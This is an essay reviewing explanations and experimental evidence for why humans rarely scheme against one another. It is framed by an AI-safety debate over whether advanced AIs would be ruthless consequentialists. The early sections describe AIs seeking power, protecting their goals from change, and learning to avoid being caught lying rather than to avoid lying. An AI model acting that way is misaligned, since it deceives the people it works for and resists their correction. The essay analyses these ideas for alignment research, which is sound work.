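# Why humans mostly do not scheme against one another: explanations from evolution, learning and social structure

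## What needs explaining, and how to compare the explanations

People who live and work together could often gain by deceiving one another, but most people pass up most of these opportunities. Philosophers have tried to explain this for centuries, and biologists, economists and psychologists have added explanations, but none is generally accepted. Some attribute the restraint to people's motives, some to the limits of their planning, and some to the society around them.

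A bookkeeper at a firm of thirty people enters the invoices, pays any bill under 500 euros without a second signature, and checks the bank statement at the end of the month. She could invent a supplier, bill the firm 400 euros a month for "document storage", and quite possibly keep doing it for years. She could go much further and win the owner's trust, gain signing authority, pin a planted error on the colleague who has begun to ask about the storage bills, and leave for a larger firm with a good reference. Some bookkeepers do steal, but a great many with the same access never do, and many of them have probably never even worked out how they would.

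A *ruthless consequentialist* would routinely consider such plans, because it picks whatever action best brings about the future it wants and gives other people weight only as means or obstacles. (Consequentialists in ethics, by contrast, usually count everybody's welfare.) The bookkeeper's longer plan is a case of *wholesale scheming*, meaning sustained, concealed planning against the people around one as a general way of life. If she pads a mileage claim after a bad week and otherwise follows the rules, that is *opportunistic cheating*. An explanation of human restraint has to explain why wholesale scheming is rare without ruling out opportunistic cheating, since people plainly do cheat.

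### Hume's knave and Byrnes's question

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but notices that a theft or a broken promise would sometimes enrich him without visibly harming society. The knave thinks the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admitted that he would struggle to convince anyone who needed an argument against this reasoning. He thought honest people's antipathy to treachery was too strong for any prospect of profit to outweigh. He added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to a larger temptation and lose their good name. A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had answered a similar figure, the Foole, by warning of exclusion from society.

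The question came up again in early December 2025, in an argument over artificial intelligence. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) described two camps. One expects powerful future AIs to be ruthless. The other sees human beings and today's language models as capable minds that mostly behave well. Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, belongs to the first camp, but he thought it should explain what lets human brains "not always act like power-seeking ruthless consequentialists".

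"Power-seeking" is included because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals all give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. A bookkeeper who wants a yacht and one who wants to endow an animal shelter both have a use for the firm's money. By the same reasoning, agents have reason to protect their goals from change. In Byrnes's example, someone bent on curing cancer has reason to make sure that they still want to cure it next year, since otherwise the work will stop. Byrnes says in a forum comment that the claim applies in full to ruthless consequentialists in particular. Most people are less attached to their goals than that, and often welcome a change in them.

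He knew of existing answers: that people are not smart or reflective enough to scheme, that evolution gave them specialised mechanisms instead of one general planner, and that their values grow piecemeal out of past rewards (shard theory). He called these "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying" but did not refute them individually. He seems to have found no named mechanism in them that would explain why people mostly do not scheme. He proposed one called Approval Reward, an inborn drive that makes other people's approval feel good, including imagined approval.

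The phrase "not always" makes Byrnes's premise very weak, and one commenter, who held that people do act ruthlessly, pressed him on it. Byrnes answered that a single kind of counterexample was enough. People want a dying relative to be comfortable in the last minutes of life, even though that comfort can have no lasting consequence for anyone. But he said he also believes a much stronger claim, that most people do not behave like psychopaths most of the time and that this is surprising. The stronger claim is the interesting one, and it needs evidence about how people behave.

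### Is ruthlessness the default?

Another reader objected to the question itself, because it treats ruthlessness as the natural state of any rational mind and every decent impulse as a restraint added later. People also act from curiosity, playfulness, a sense of beauty, and attachment to particular people and places. On this view, a complex mind in a rich environment naturally develops many interacting drives, and single-minded scheming is the pathology that needs explaining.

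Byrnes replied that a thing picked at random would indeed not be ruthless, but it would be something like a rock, and not clever either. He expanded the exchange the following February. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that whether a mind will be ruthless depends on how it gets its abilities. A mind that can found companies or invent sciences is not choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations hold up in practice. Either the mind has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it imitates what skilled humans do. A mind that searches will find lies and thefts among its options, and will use them wherever they work unless something in it prevents this. Imitating humans brings human decency with it, and he believes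 that language models get most of their abilities this way. The human species had nobody to imitate when it invented writing and industry. People invented them by wanting things and planning for them, so human brains are the kind of mind Byrnes would expect to be ruthless, but evolution then added social instincts.

The objector accepted much of this and then made a better argument. The only known example of human-level general intelligence is deeply social, so a theory that treats it as an anomaly may be mistaken. Perhaps a mind cannot understand people well enough to manipulate them without also coming to care about them. Byrnes offered two pieces of evidence against that. First, roughly 1% of people are, in his word, "sociopathic". Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a personality pattern of weak guilt and concern for others, often with impulsiveness. Second, everyone else can understand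 an enemy without feeling any kindness, as when people lock a prison door because they know the prisoners want to get out.

The prison door is good evidence that someone can understand people without caring about them. It is weaker evidence about which condition is the default, because caring may be the normal state even if it can be switched off. The argument about planning rests on a theory of the brain that Byrnes himself describes as idiosyncratic. Still, anyone who grants that the bookkeeper would probably profit from her scheme can ask why she passes it up, whatever they believe about minds in general.

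### Keeping accounts of a scheme

The candidate explanations are easier to compare if each has a place in a single sum. The one below is a bookkeeping device made up for that purpose. Neither Hume nor Byrnes proposed it, and nobody supposes that people work it out in their heads. A scheme pays if

pG − (1 − p)L − h > 0

where p is the chance that it succeeds, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it comes to light, and h the agent's own aversion to doing it, measured in the same units. A ruthless consequentialist has an h of zero.

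Suppose that G is 100 and L is 300. Without h, the scheme has a positive expected profit only when 100p is greater than 300(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.75. At p = 0.8 the expected profit is 80 − 60 = 20, so an aversion greater than 20 still stops the scheme. As p approaches 1, the expected loss approaches zero and the aversion needed to stop the scheme rises to 100. Hume's knave waits for these safe occasions, and Hume's claim about honest people amounts to saying that their h is larger than any G available to them.

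It matters a good deal whether a scruple adds to h or to L. Byrnes observes that a planner trained on "it's bad to lie" tends to end up with "it's bad to get caught lying". With the same G and L, a scheme is worthwhile for an agent that puts a weight of 60 on the lie itself only if p exceeds 0.9, whereas for an agent that puts the 60 on exposure, raising L to 360, the threshold is about 0.78. The two agents may behave identically for years when the lies are small and told in front of people who would notice.

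*Internal restraint* is anything in a person's motives or thinking that stops them from scheming when it would benefit them. *External restraint* is anything in their surroundings that makes a scheme fail or harm the schemer more than it helps. External restraint affects p, G and L in the sum, while internal restraint either affects h or acts before the sum, by keeping the scheme from coming to mind.

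| Explanation | Term it acts on | Effect on whether the scheme comes to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Limited intelligence | Lowers p, since clumsy schemes fail | Large: many schemes are too hard to find |
| Evolved modules | May supply part of h | Large: no general planner goes looking |
| Values learned from reward | Raises h | Some: past reward shapes which plans occur to a person |
| Innate sympathy and approval | Raises h | Some: an ugly thought can itself feel bad |
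| Punishment, reputation and exclusion | Raises L, lowers p | Little, except through habit |
| Rough equality of strength | Lowers p and G, raises L | Little |

The calculation covers a single scheme, but a habitual schemer has to escape detection many times. If each fraud has an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that twenty all go unnoticed is about 36%. External restraint therefore works more strongly against habitual scheming than against the occasional padded claim. This changes if early successes give the schemer the power to suppress later discoveries, which is how the bookkeeper would use signing authority.

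### Why a trait spread, and how it works now

Some of the explanations in the table may be compatible. Biologists distinguish *ultimate* explanations, of why selection favoured a trait, from *proximate* explanations, of how the trait works in a living individual. Pain spread because animals that avoided injury left more offspring, but it protects an individual by making injury hurt. Byrnes points out that people who cannot feel pain are often careless with their bodies even when they know the damage will harm them later, so knowing the ultimate reason for pain is a poor substitute for feeling it.

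The discussion under Byrnes's post mixed up the two kinds of explanation. One commenter proposed that people lack ruthlessness "because of evolution". Evolution favoured those who seemed useful to the tribe, the commenter argued, and the easiest way to seem useful was to care about being useful. Another replied that evolution underlies every human behaviour, ruthless or kind, and that Approval Reward would be the next step in the same causal chain. That seems right. The evolutionary story, if true, explains why the drive exists, and the drive in turn explains what happens inside the bookkeeper on a given afternoon.

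The distinction also helps explain how an external restraint can become an internal one. Suppose that bands of hunter-gatherers expelled their cheats for thousands of generations. For each cheat at the time, expulsion was a large L. If it also favoured people who disliked cheating, their descendants would inherit that dislike as an h, which would still restrain them in an office where nobody gets expelled. So evidence that punishment shaped human motives does not show that fear of punishment is what restrains people today.

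### When cooperation pays without scruples

Some good behaviour needs no h. The standard illustration is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each decide whether to help without knowing what the other will do. A player who helps loses c points and gives the other player b points, where b is larger than c. If both help, each gains b − c. If neither does, each gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, refusing avoids losing c, so two players who care only about their own score both refuse, and both do worse than if they had helped.

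Now let the game repeat, with a chance w after every round that there will be another. Suppose one player helps until the other refuses, and after that never helps again. Someone who keeps helping this partner earns b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who refuses earns b once and nothing afterwards. Helping does at least as well when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

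Suppose two nurses cover each other's shifts, and each loses 2 by covering and gains 5 by being covered. Steady helping is then worthwhile only if the chance of another occasion, w, is at least 40%. At w = 0.5, steady helping is worth 6, while taking one free shift and never returning the favour is worth 5. At w = 0.3, steady helping is worth only about 4.3, so taking the free shift is better. At w = 0.5, two ruthless consequentialists would cover for each other as reliably as two kind people, so an observer could not infer their motives from their good behaviour.

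A commenter under the post defended tipping at a restaurant they would never visit again as rational. They argued that the world is unpredictable, that the waiter might save their life that very evening, and that doing what the community approves of is an easy policy to follow when nobody can calculate everything. Byrnes replied that he wears boots in snow as a rule, but because he understands the reason for the rule, he leaves them off when that reason does not apply, and does better than if he always wore them. A clever enough egoist would treat honesty the same way. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, had already described the mistake he saw here, which is to assume that an agent whose interests favour cooperation in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. If the bookkeeper is retiring on Friday and nobody will ever look at the storage account again, then w is near zero and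 p is near one, and something else has to explain her honesty that week.

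## How often people cheat when they could

Nobody can directly observe why the bookkeeper stays honest in her last week at the firm, so experimenters have put large numbers of people in situations where they would gain by lying, nobody could trace the lie, and the people involved would not deal with one another again.

### Rolling a die in private

Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced the most widely used design in 2013. In a common version, a participant rolls a six-sided die in private, reports the number and receives that many dollars. Nobody can show that a reported 6 is a lie. In the sum from the previous section, p is 1 and L is zero, so a ruthless consequentialist reports a 6 whatever the die shows.

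An experimenter can still measure lying in the group, because dice have known odds. If 600 people all report honestly, about 100 should report a 1. If only 48 do, about 52 of the people who rolled a 1 must have claimed a higher number. Experimenters can also use the average report, which would be about 3.5 if everybody were honest and 6 if everybody lied as much as possible. They express the rise above 3.5 as a share of the gap between 3.5 and 6, so a group that averages 4 has taken 20% of the possible gain.

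*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016; final version 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, using dice, coins or draws from an urn, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people took about 23% of what they could have gained by lying. On a die that pays one to six dollars, that means an average claim of about $4.09. Economists had assumed for decades that people in this position would take all of the possible gain.

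The stakes hardly affected how much people cheated. The most a liar could gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the share of it that people took by half a percentage point at most. People who reported repeatedly claimed somewhat less than those who reported once. In most of the experiments the money came from the researchers, whom few people would think of as victims, but people behaved much the same in nearly a dozen studies where it came from another participant.

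An average of 23% could mean that a quarter of people claimed the maximum or that most people exaggerated a little, so it doesn't show how many lied. Some people certainly exaggerated without claiming the maximum, because in almost every six-sided version people reported the second-best number more than one time in six. A liar who cared only about money would have no reason to claim five dollars when claiming six was just as safe.

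Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people don't lie more. In one, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws won the higher prize. Losing participants were almost 30 percentage points more likely to claim a win when wins were common. A dislike of lying cannot explain this by itself, because the lie is the same in both cases, but a claimed win looks more suspicious when the urn holds few winners. In another experiment, a computer made the draw so that the researchers could check it afterwards, and people over-claimed less even though they remained anonymous. Models based only on a wish to look honest don't fit the data either, because they often predict that everyone will give the same report, which never happened. Only two of the models tested fit all the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a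 wish to be seen as honest.

Both wishes belong in h, since a false report could not cost these participants any money. The wish to be seen as honest is less dependable, because it weakens as a lie becomes harder to suspect.

### How many people lie

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covers 565 experiments and 44,050 choices. Many of the experiments are the same as those already described, so it is only partly independent confirmation, but it also includes two other designs. In a sender–receiver game, one participant knows what each option pays each player, advises the other on which to choose, and earns more if the other believes a false message. In a matrix task, people solve number puzzles against the clock, mark their own work and pay themselves.

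| Task | Share of the possible gain taken | Estimated share of people who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |

In the matrix task, about half the people cheated, but they falsely claimed only 17% of the puzzles they had failed to solve. A perfect score would have been hard to believe, since in 91% of the experiments no participant solved every puzzle.

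The right-hand column is less reliable than the middle one. Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of behavioural research, checked some of the extreme cases. In one experiment, 60 students flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for each tails. The method treats only people who report the worst result as surely honest, and since no student reported zero tails, it put the share of liars at 100%. Yet an honest group of that size would have included only about four people with no tails. An experiment on lying for a Lindt chocolate counted 48 times in the coin-flip average because it was run in 16 countries under three conditions. Counting it once would raise the share of coin-flip liars from 30% to 35%. In reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and estimated the share of liars at 30% for coin flips and 50% for die rolls. The die-roll figure is an upper limit, because it is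 based on people who rolled the worst number and so had the most reason to lie.

Parts of this literature have worse problems than averaging. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a much-cited paper on honesty pledges because someone appeared to have fabricated the data from its field experiment. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce a well-known finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating on the matrix task, and could not do so across about two dozen laboratories. Both cases concern ways of making people more honest. The basic rate of cheating in die rolls is better established, because dozens of teams measured it separately and Abeler and colleagues obtained the raw data for 54 of their 90 studies.

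### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know they are being studied. To get around this, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets for *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). They did this at the counters of banks, museums, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant claimed to have found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and business cards giving the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see who would write to the owner.

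Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets with $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with $94.15.

Few people predicted this. For the American wallets, 279 leading academic economists expected return rates of 69%, 69% and 66% as the amount of money inside increased, and members of the public expected a steep fall.

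Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the result. Money made about the same difference whether or not there were security cameras or other people present, and results did not differ meaningfully between American states with different laws on lost property. Employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the cash either, since more than 98% of the money was still there in the reported wallets that were checked. Cohn and colleagues think people return wallets partly out of concern for the owner and partly because they do not want to see themselves as thieves. People reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets without one, though a stranger's key is worthless to the finder. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

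If that is right, the sum in the previous section needs correcting, because it treats h as a fixed amount that a large enough G will always outweigh. For wallets, h seems to rise with G, and over this range it rises faster than G.

Critics objected that whether people email a wallet's owner is a poor test of honesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, which had come last of the 40 countries, but they also went back to ask for the wallets. Owners got an email in 27.4% of cases, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets, according to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*, a report on a Chinese news portal. Yang's team argued that people in collectivist cultures tend to show honesty by keeping a wallet safe, which counting emails does not measure.

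Three of the original researchers, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, replied in *A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures*. They showed that the link between collectivism and safekeeping came from an error in the regressions, which included both a separate term for each city and a measure of collectivism that those terms already determined. They found no significant link in any of 4,400 corrected versions. In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with them about that error but took no position on the wider dispute. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that, among recovered wallets that had held money, some was missing from 13% when nobody had emailed and from 5% when somebody had. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

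The critics have a point that the email rate probably understates honesty, since an employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and forgets about it has stolen nothing. But the recovery rate may overstate honesty, because it is harder to keep a wallet when someone returns to ask for it. The dispute casts less doubt on the effect of money than on the ranking of countries, because employees in the Chinese experiment also sent emails more often when the wallet contained money.

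### Danish taxes

Ninety-four dollars would change few people's lives, but taxes involve much larger sums. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) compared what people do with and without an outside check. They worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and had a random half thoroughly audited.

Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who leaves it out will almost certainly be caught. Evasion on that income was around 0.3%, compared with around 40% on income that only the taxpayers themselves reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Because other parties report about 95% of all income, total evasion was only about 2%. Researchers also sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by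 others.

Most Danish taxpayers have little opportunity to cheat, so the 2% figure alone doesn't show that they are remarkably honest. The 40% figure also needs some caution, because it is a share of money rather than of people, and the self-employed may differ from employees in more than opportunity. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refrain from cheating only because they dislike it.

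The die-roll and tax findings may be compatible. A die-roll participant is asked a direct question and has to tell a new lie to cheat. Someone who leaves cash earnings off a tax form may think of it as keeping their own money, and may know many others who do the same. If h depends on how much an act feels like theft, as the wallet experiment suggests, it could be large in one setting and small in the other.

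### A few prolific liars

People also differ widely in how often they lie, which averages do not show. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% said none, and 5% of the sample accounted for nearly half of all the lies. One day's answers cannot distinguish habitual liars from people who lied unusually often that day, so Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for 91 days. Roughly three quarters told few lies throughout, and a small group lied a great deal.

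People may lie when asked how often they lie. To check for this, Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014) had some of their Dutch participants also roll a die and report the result. Those who admitted to more lies also claimed higher rolls, but only 51 people rolled the die, so this is modest evidence that the self-reports were honest. Most everyday lies are also far too small to count as scheming.

The skew still matters for explaining restraint, because if everyone had the same moderate h, lying would be spread fairly evenly among people with similar opportunities. The survey looks more like a population in which most people have a high h and a few have almost none. Psychopathy may account for some of those few. But the die-roll data rule out a clean division into honest people and liars, since so many people in those experiments lie a little.

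### Are people ruthless after all?

The commenter who questioned Byrnes's premise thought that humans do act like ruthless power-seekers, and that people miss this only because they have a naive picture of effective power-seeking. Among capable neighbours with long memories, someone who wants power does better by being pleasant, keeping promises and building alliances than by open villainy. A participant in another forum discussion similarly said that office employees mislead their managers a good deal, and that junior staff would flatter managers more if colleagues wouldn't notice.

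Ordinary cooperation cannot test the claim that people are nice for strategic reasons, as the example of the two nurses showed. The claim makes a distinctive prediction only when people no longer gain from being nice, as in the private die roll. People who were nice for strategic reasons would take nearly all of the possible gain, but on average people took a quarter. Higher stakes and repeated chances did not increase cheating, and wallets with more money in them did not disappear more often. These results count against the objection that honesty is an easy habit and that a few dollars are not worth the trouble of breaking it.

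So the claim is false of most people in small matters. It is harder to dismiss in large ones, because people do plot for power and money on a large scale. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other insiders to overthrow a government illegally, or about seven a year. Roughly half succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. With p at 0.5, the sum is positive only if G is greater than L + 2h. Plotters faced prison or death if they failed, so G must have been very large unless they misjudged their chances or believed that they were saving the country.

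Fraud is more common than coups and easier to miss. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen's former clients came under unusual scrutiny, and the extra frauds found among them suggested that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. From this, they estimated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (2024) collected 1,921 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The typical fraud had run for a year before anyone discovered it, and the sample leaves out frauds that were never discovered.

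These numbers show that people can sustain secret plans against those around them, but not that most people live that way. Fraud at one company in ten may involve only a handful of executives at each, among tens of thousands of employees. A coup may be the only conspiracy an officer ever joins. Plotters also have to trust one another, often with their lives, so a coup depends on people who are less broadly ruthless than a ruthless consequentialist, because they deceive their government but stay loyal to their friends.

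### From small stakes to large schemes

A participant who turns down an extra five dollars shows that her h for that lie is more than five dollars. The bookkeeper could take 4,800 euros a year. It is unclear whether h grows as fast as G between those amounts, because no ethics board will let researchers tempt thousands of people with a life-changing sum. The wallet results suggest that it does up to about a hundred dollars, and the Danish audits suggest that for some kinds of cheating it does not.

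Abeler and colleagues list several studies in which behaviour in these tasks correlates with cheating elsewhere. Hanna and Wang (2017), for example, found that Indian nurses who claimed suspiciously high die rolls were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This shows that the tasks measure a real difference between people, but it doesn't show how any of them would respond to a much larger temptation.

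Even with bigger prizes, die-roll experiments would measure only how people respond to a temptation in front of them, not how often they look for one or whether they could carry out a scheme. The experimenter hands the participant an opportunity to cheat that takes one false number and a few seconds. The bookkeeper has to think of her scheme herself, then produce false documents, invent a cover story, and remember for months what she has told to whom.

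Any explanation of human restraint therefore has to fit these facts:

1. Most of the possible gain from an untraceable lie goes unclaimed, at least when it is worth 50 dollars or less.
2. Many people cheat a little and stop well short of the maximum, especially where a bigger claim would look suspicious.
3. Raising the stakes within this range does not produce much more cheating, and with lost wallets it produced less.
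4. Tax evasion is rare where someone else reports the income and common where nobody does.
5. A small minority tells a large share of the lies.
6. Some people do carry out long, concealed schemes for money or power, often with accomplices to whom they stay loyal.

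## Limited intelligence: people may be too poor at planning to scheme

The bookkeeper may be honest because she isn't clever enough to scheme. Byrnes mentioned this explanation but dismissed it. People who offer it tend to conflate three different claims, and the evidence bears on each differently.

In the *imagination version* of this explanation, schemes do not occur to people. A bookkeeper handles invoices all day without noticing that she could write a false one. In the *execution version*, she notices but knows she would leave a trail. In the *reflection version*, she wants conflicting things, such as money, free weekends and her colleagues' good opinion, and has never thought hard enough to turn them into a single goal worth years of deceit.

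Each version makes a different prediction about cleverer people. If imagination is the limit, they should notice more chances to cheat and do so more often. If execution is the limit, they should attempt bigger schemes and get away with more of them. Even a little extra skill would help a habitual schemer a great deal, since raising the chance of hiding each fraud from 95% to 99% raises the chance of hiding twenty in a row from about 36% to 82%. If reflection is the limit, cleverer people should be more single-minded, and above some unspecified level of intelligence they should become ruthless.

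The imagination and execution versions cannot explain why people turn down easy, safe gains. Saying "six" after a private die roll takes no ingenuity, yet people left most of the possible gain unclaimed. The two versions might still explain why people who cheat a little seldom go on to wholesale scheming, which takes far more planning.

### Clever players in repeated games

Economists have measured how intelligence affects cooperation. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (working paper 2016; final version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave University of Warwick students a test of abstract reasoning and invited them back two days later. Without telling the students why, the researchers put higher scorers together in some sessions and lower scorers in others. The students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous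 partner for each game. The whole project had 792 participants, some of whom played other games or were grouped by personality.

Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both refused. If only one refused, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the higher scorers reached 80 to 90%, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from small lapses. Students in the lower-scoring groups more often refused to cooperate right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but risked the partner's future cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people fail to apply a rule they can state.

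Another treatment suggests that the cleverer students were not simply nicer. When the researchers cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one odd session of higher scorers. The payoffs help to explain why. For a student choosing between always refusing and cooperating until the partner refuses, cooperating is the better bet at 75% if at least about 16% of partners would return it. At 50%, about 38% would have to. Proto and colleagues conclude that their cleverer subjects were not unconditional cooperators. The two groups also did not differ in how far they said they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. Intelligence seems to have made the students better at getting points, which sometimes required cooperation.

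Students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that covers trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the first round, but most of that lead disappeared as everyone gained experience.

The researchers also tried the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which each player prefers a different outcome and both get nothing unless they settle on the same one. Taking turns is the fair solution. Higher scorers took turns more often, but the two groups reached agreement about equally often and earned about the same. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, the groups hardly differed. Intelligence made a large difference to cooperation only where a player could make a gain now that led to a larger loss later.

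When sessions mixed students of higher and lower intelligence, cooperation rose among both groups and their earnings converged towards the end. None of these results shows clever people exploiting the rest, but the students did not know one another's scores. In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about their partners' intelligence. Cleverer players then placed less trust in partners with lower scores in the prisoner's dilemma, and in one version of the Battle of the Sexes they tried to force the outcome they preferred.

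A one-shot game is a better test of kindness than a repeated one, and Proto and colleagues describe one from Burks and colleagues (2009). One player could send money to another, who could then send some back. People with higher intelligence test scores sent more. When deciding what to return, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had not. A ruthless consequentialist would have returned nothing. This was a single experiment with modest sums, but its results are the opposite of what one would expect if people were decent only because they lacked intelligence.

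### Intelligence and dark traits

Psychologists have looked for a link between intelligence and a general readiness to exploit people. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people. The "dark triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cool willingness to manipulate others. Under the "evil genius" hypothesis, more intelligent people have more of these traits, perhaps because they can better avoid the consequences of treating others badly. Under the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people manipulate others because they cannot succeed in more respectable ways.

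Neither held up. The average correlations between the traits and intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation between people. Machiavellianism was associated with slightly higher intelligence among students (0.08) and slightly lower intelligence among other adults (−0.04), but O'Boyle and colleagues had too few studies to draw firm conclusions from such differences.

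The traits came mostly from self-report questionnaires, which a skilled manipulator has good reason to answer dishonestly. The review also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly all the samples came from the United States and Canada. A more serious limitation is that these questionnaires measure willingness to manipulate rather than ability. The result suggests that h in the sum does not shrink as intelligence grows, but it provides little evidence about p, because two people with equally weak scruples may differ greatly in their ability to carry out a scheme.

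People with criminal records tend to score lower on intelligence tests and higher on dark traits. The execution version can explain this, since the police catch clumsy offenders more easily, but the same pattern would appear if less able people committed more crimes.

### Does time to think make people selfish?

If people are decent because they have not thought it through, time to think should make them more selfish. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported this effect in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. They put people in groups of four and asked each person how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who paid it. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

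Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) coordinated 21 laboratories that repeated one of the experiments, and they did not reproduce the finding. When everyone was counted, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more. About two thirds of those under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rule, as the original analysis had done, the time-pressure group gave about 10 points more. But this exclusion means the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned. People who manage to answer in ten seconds may be more generous to begin with, or may differ in how well they understand the game.

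Meta-analyses have not consistently found that intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found that prompting people to rely on intuition increased cooperation when cooperating could not benefit them later. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller effect. There was no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to follow their emotions.

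Response times in the Warwick games suggest another explanation for the original pattern, that a quick choice may simply be the one a person is used to making. Students in the higher-scoring groups took longer to refuse than to cooperate. In the lower-scoring groups, where cooperation had never become usual, the difference was small and not statistically significant. In any case, making a choice on a screen in ten seconds is very different from the reflection that would turn someone's mixed wants into a life plan, so the failure of this research is only weak evidence against the reflection version.

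### Bigger brains and more deception

The best support for the limited-intelligence explanation comes from a comparison across species. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp (2004) collected field reports of primates deceiving members of their own group, for instance by concealing interest in food until a rival had left. After adjusting for how much time researchers had spent watching each species, they found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is heavily involved in planning and perception, deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect of its own.

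The data are anecdotes that observers thought worth writing down, and most describe a brief trick rather than a lasting plot. Even so, they make it plausible that some animals are honest because they lack the brainpower to deceive. The argument is harder to extend to humans, whose neocortex is far larger than any other primate's. If brainpower limits deception, people should be the least restrained primates. They may well tell the most lies, but this doesn't explain why they pass up so many chances to tell more.

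### People already plan for decades

The main objection to the limited-intelligence explanation is that people are good at planning. They train for fifteen years to become surgeons, pay off houses over thirty, and have built railways and semiconductor factories. Learning double-entry bookkeeping is harder than inventing a fake supplier of document storage. People can also conceal their plans. A family that arranges a surprise party keeps a secret for weeks, recruits helpers, gives each of them a cover story and tricks the guest of honour into coming to the right place at the right time.

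The limited-intelligence explanation is weakest when it claims that people fail to imagine schemes. Since 2002, American auditing standards have required audit teams to discuss how a client's own staff might commit fraud. The accountants in those meetings are ordinary members of the profession, and they think of schemes when asked. A bookkeeper who never thinks of a false invoice probably hasn't tried to think of ways to steal. She will spend an evening looking for a cheaper mortgage but never one looking for ways to rob her employer, and her motives are more likely than her ability to explain the difference.

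Railways and semiconductor factories are weaker evidence against the execution version, because they are joint projects carried out in the open. Engineers check one another's calculations, and someone calls the manager who forgets a delivery. A schemer working alone gives up nearly all of that help, because the people who could point out her mistakes are the people she is deceiving. She must also outwit colleagues who are generally about as clever as she is. A secret plan is therefore harder to carry out than an honest plan of the same length, which may partly explain why wholesale scheming is rarer than petty cheating such as padding mileage claims.

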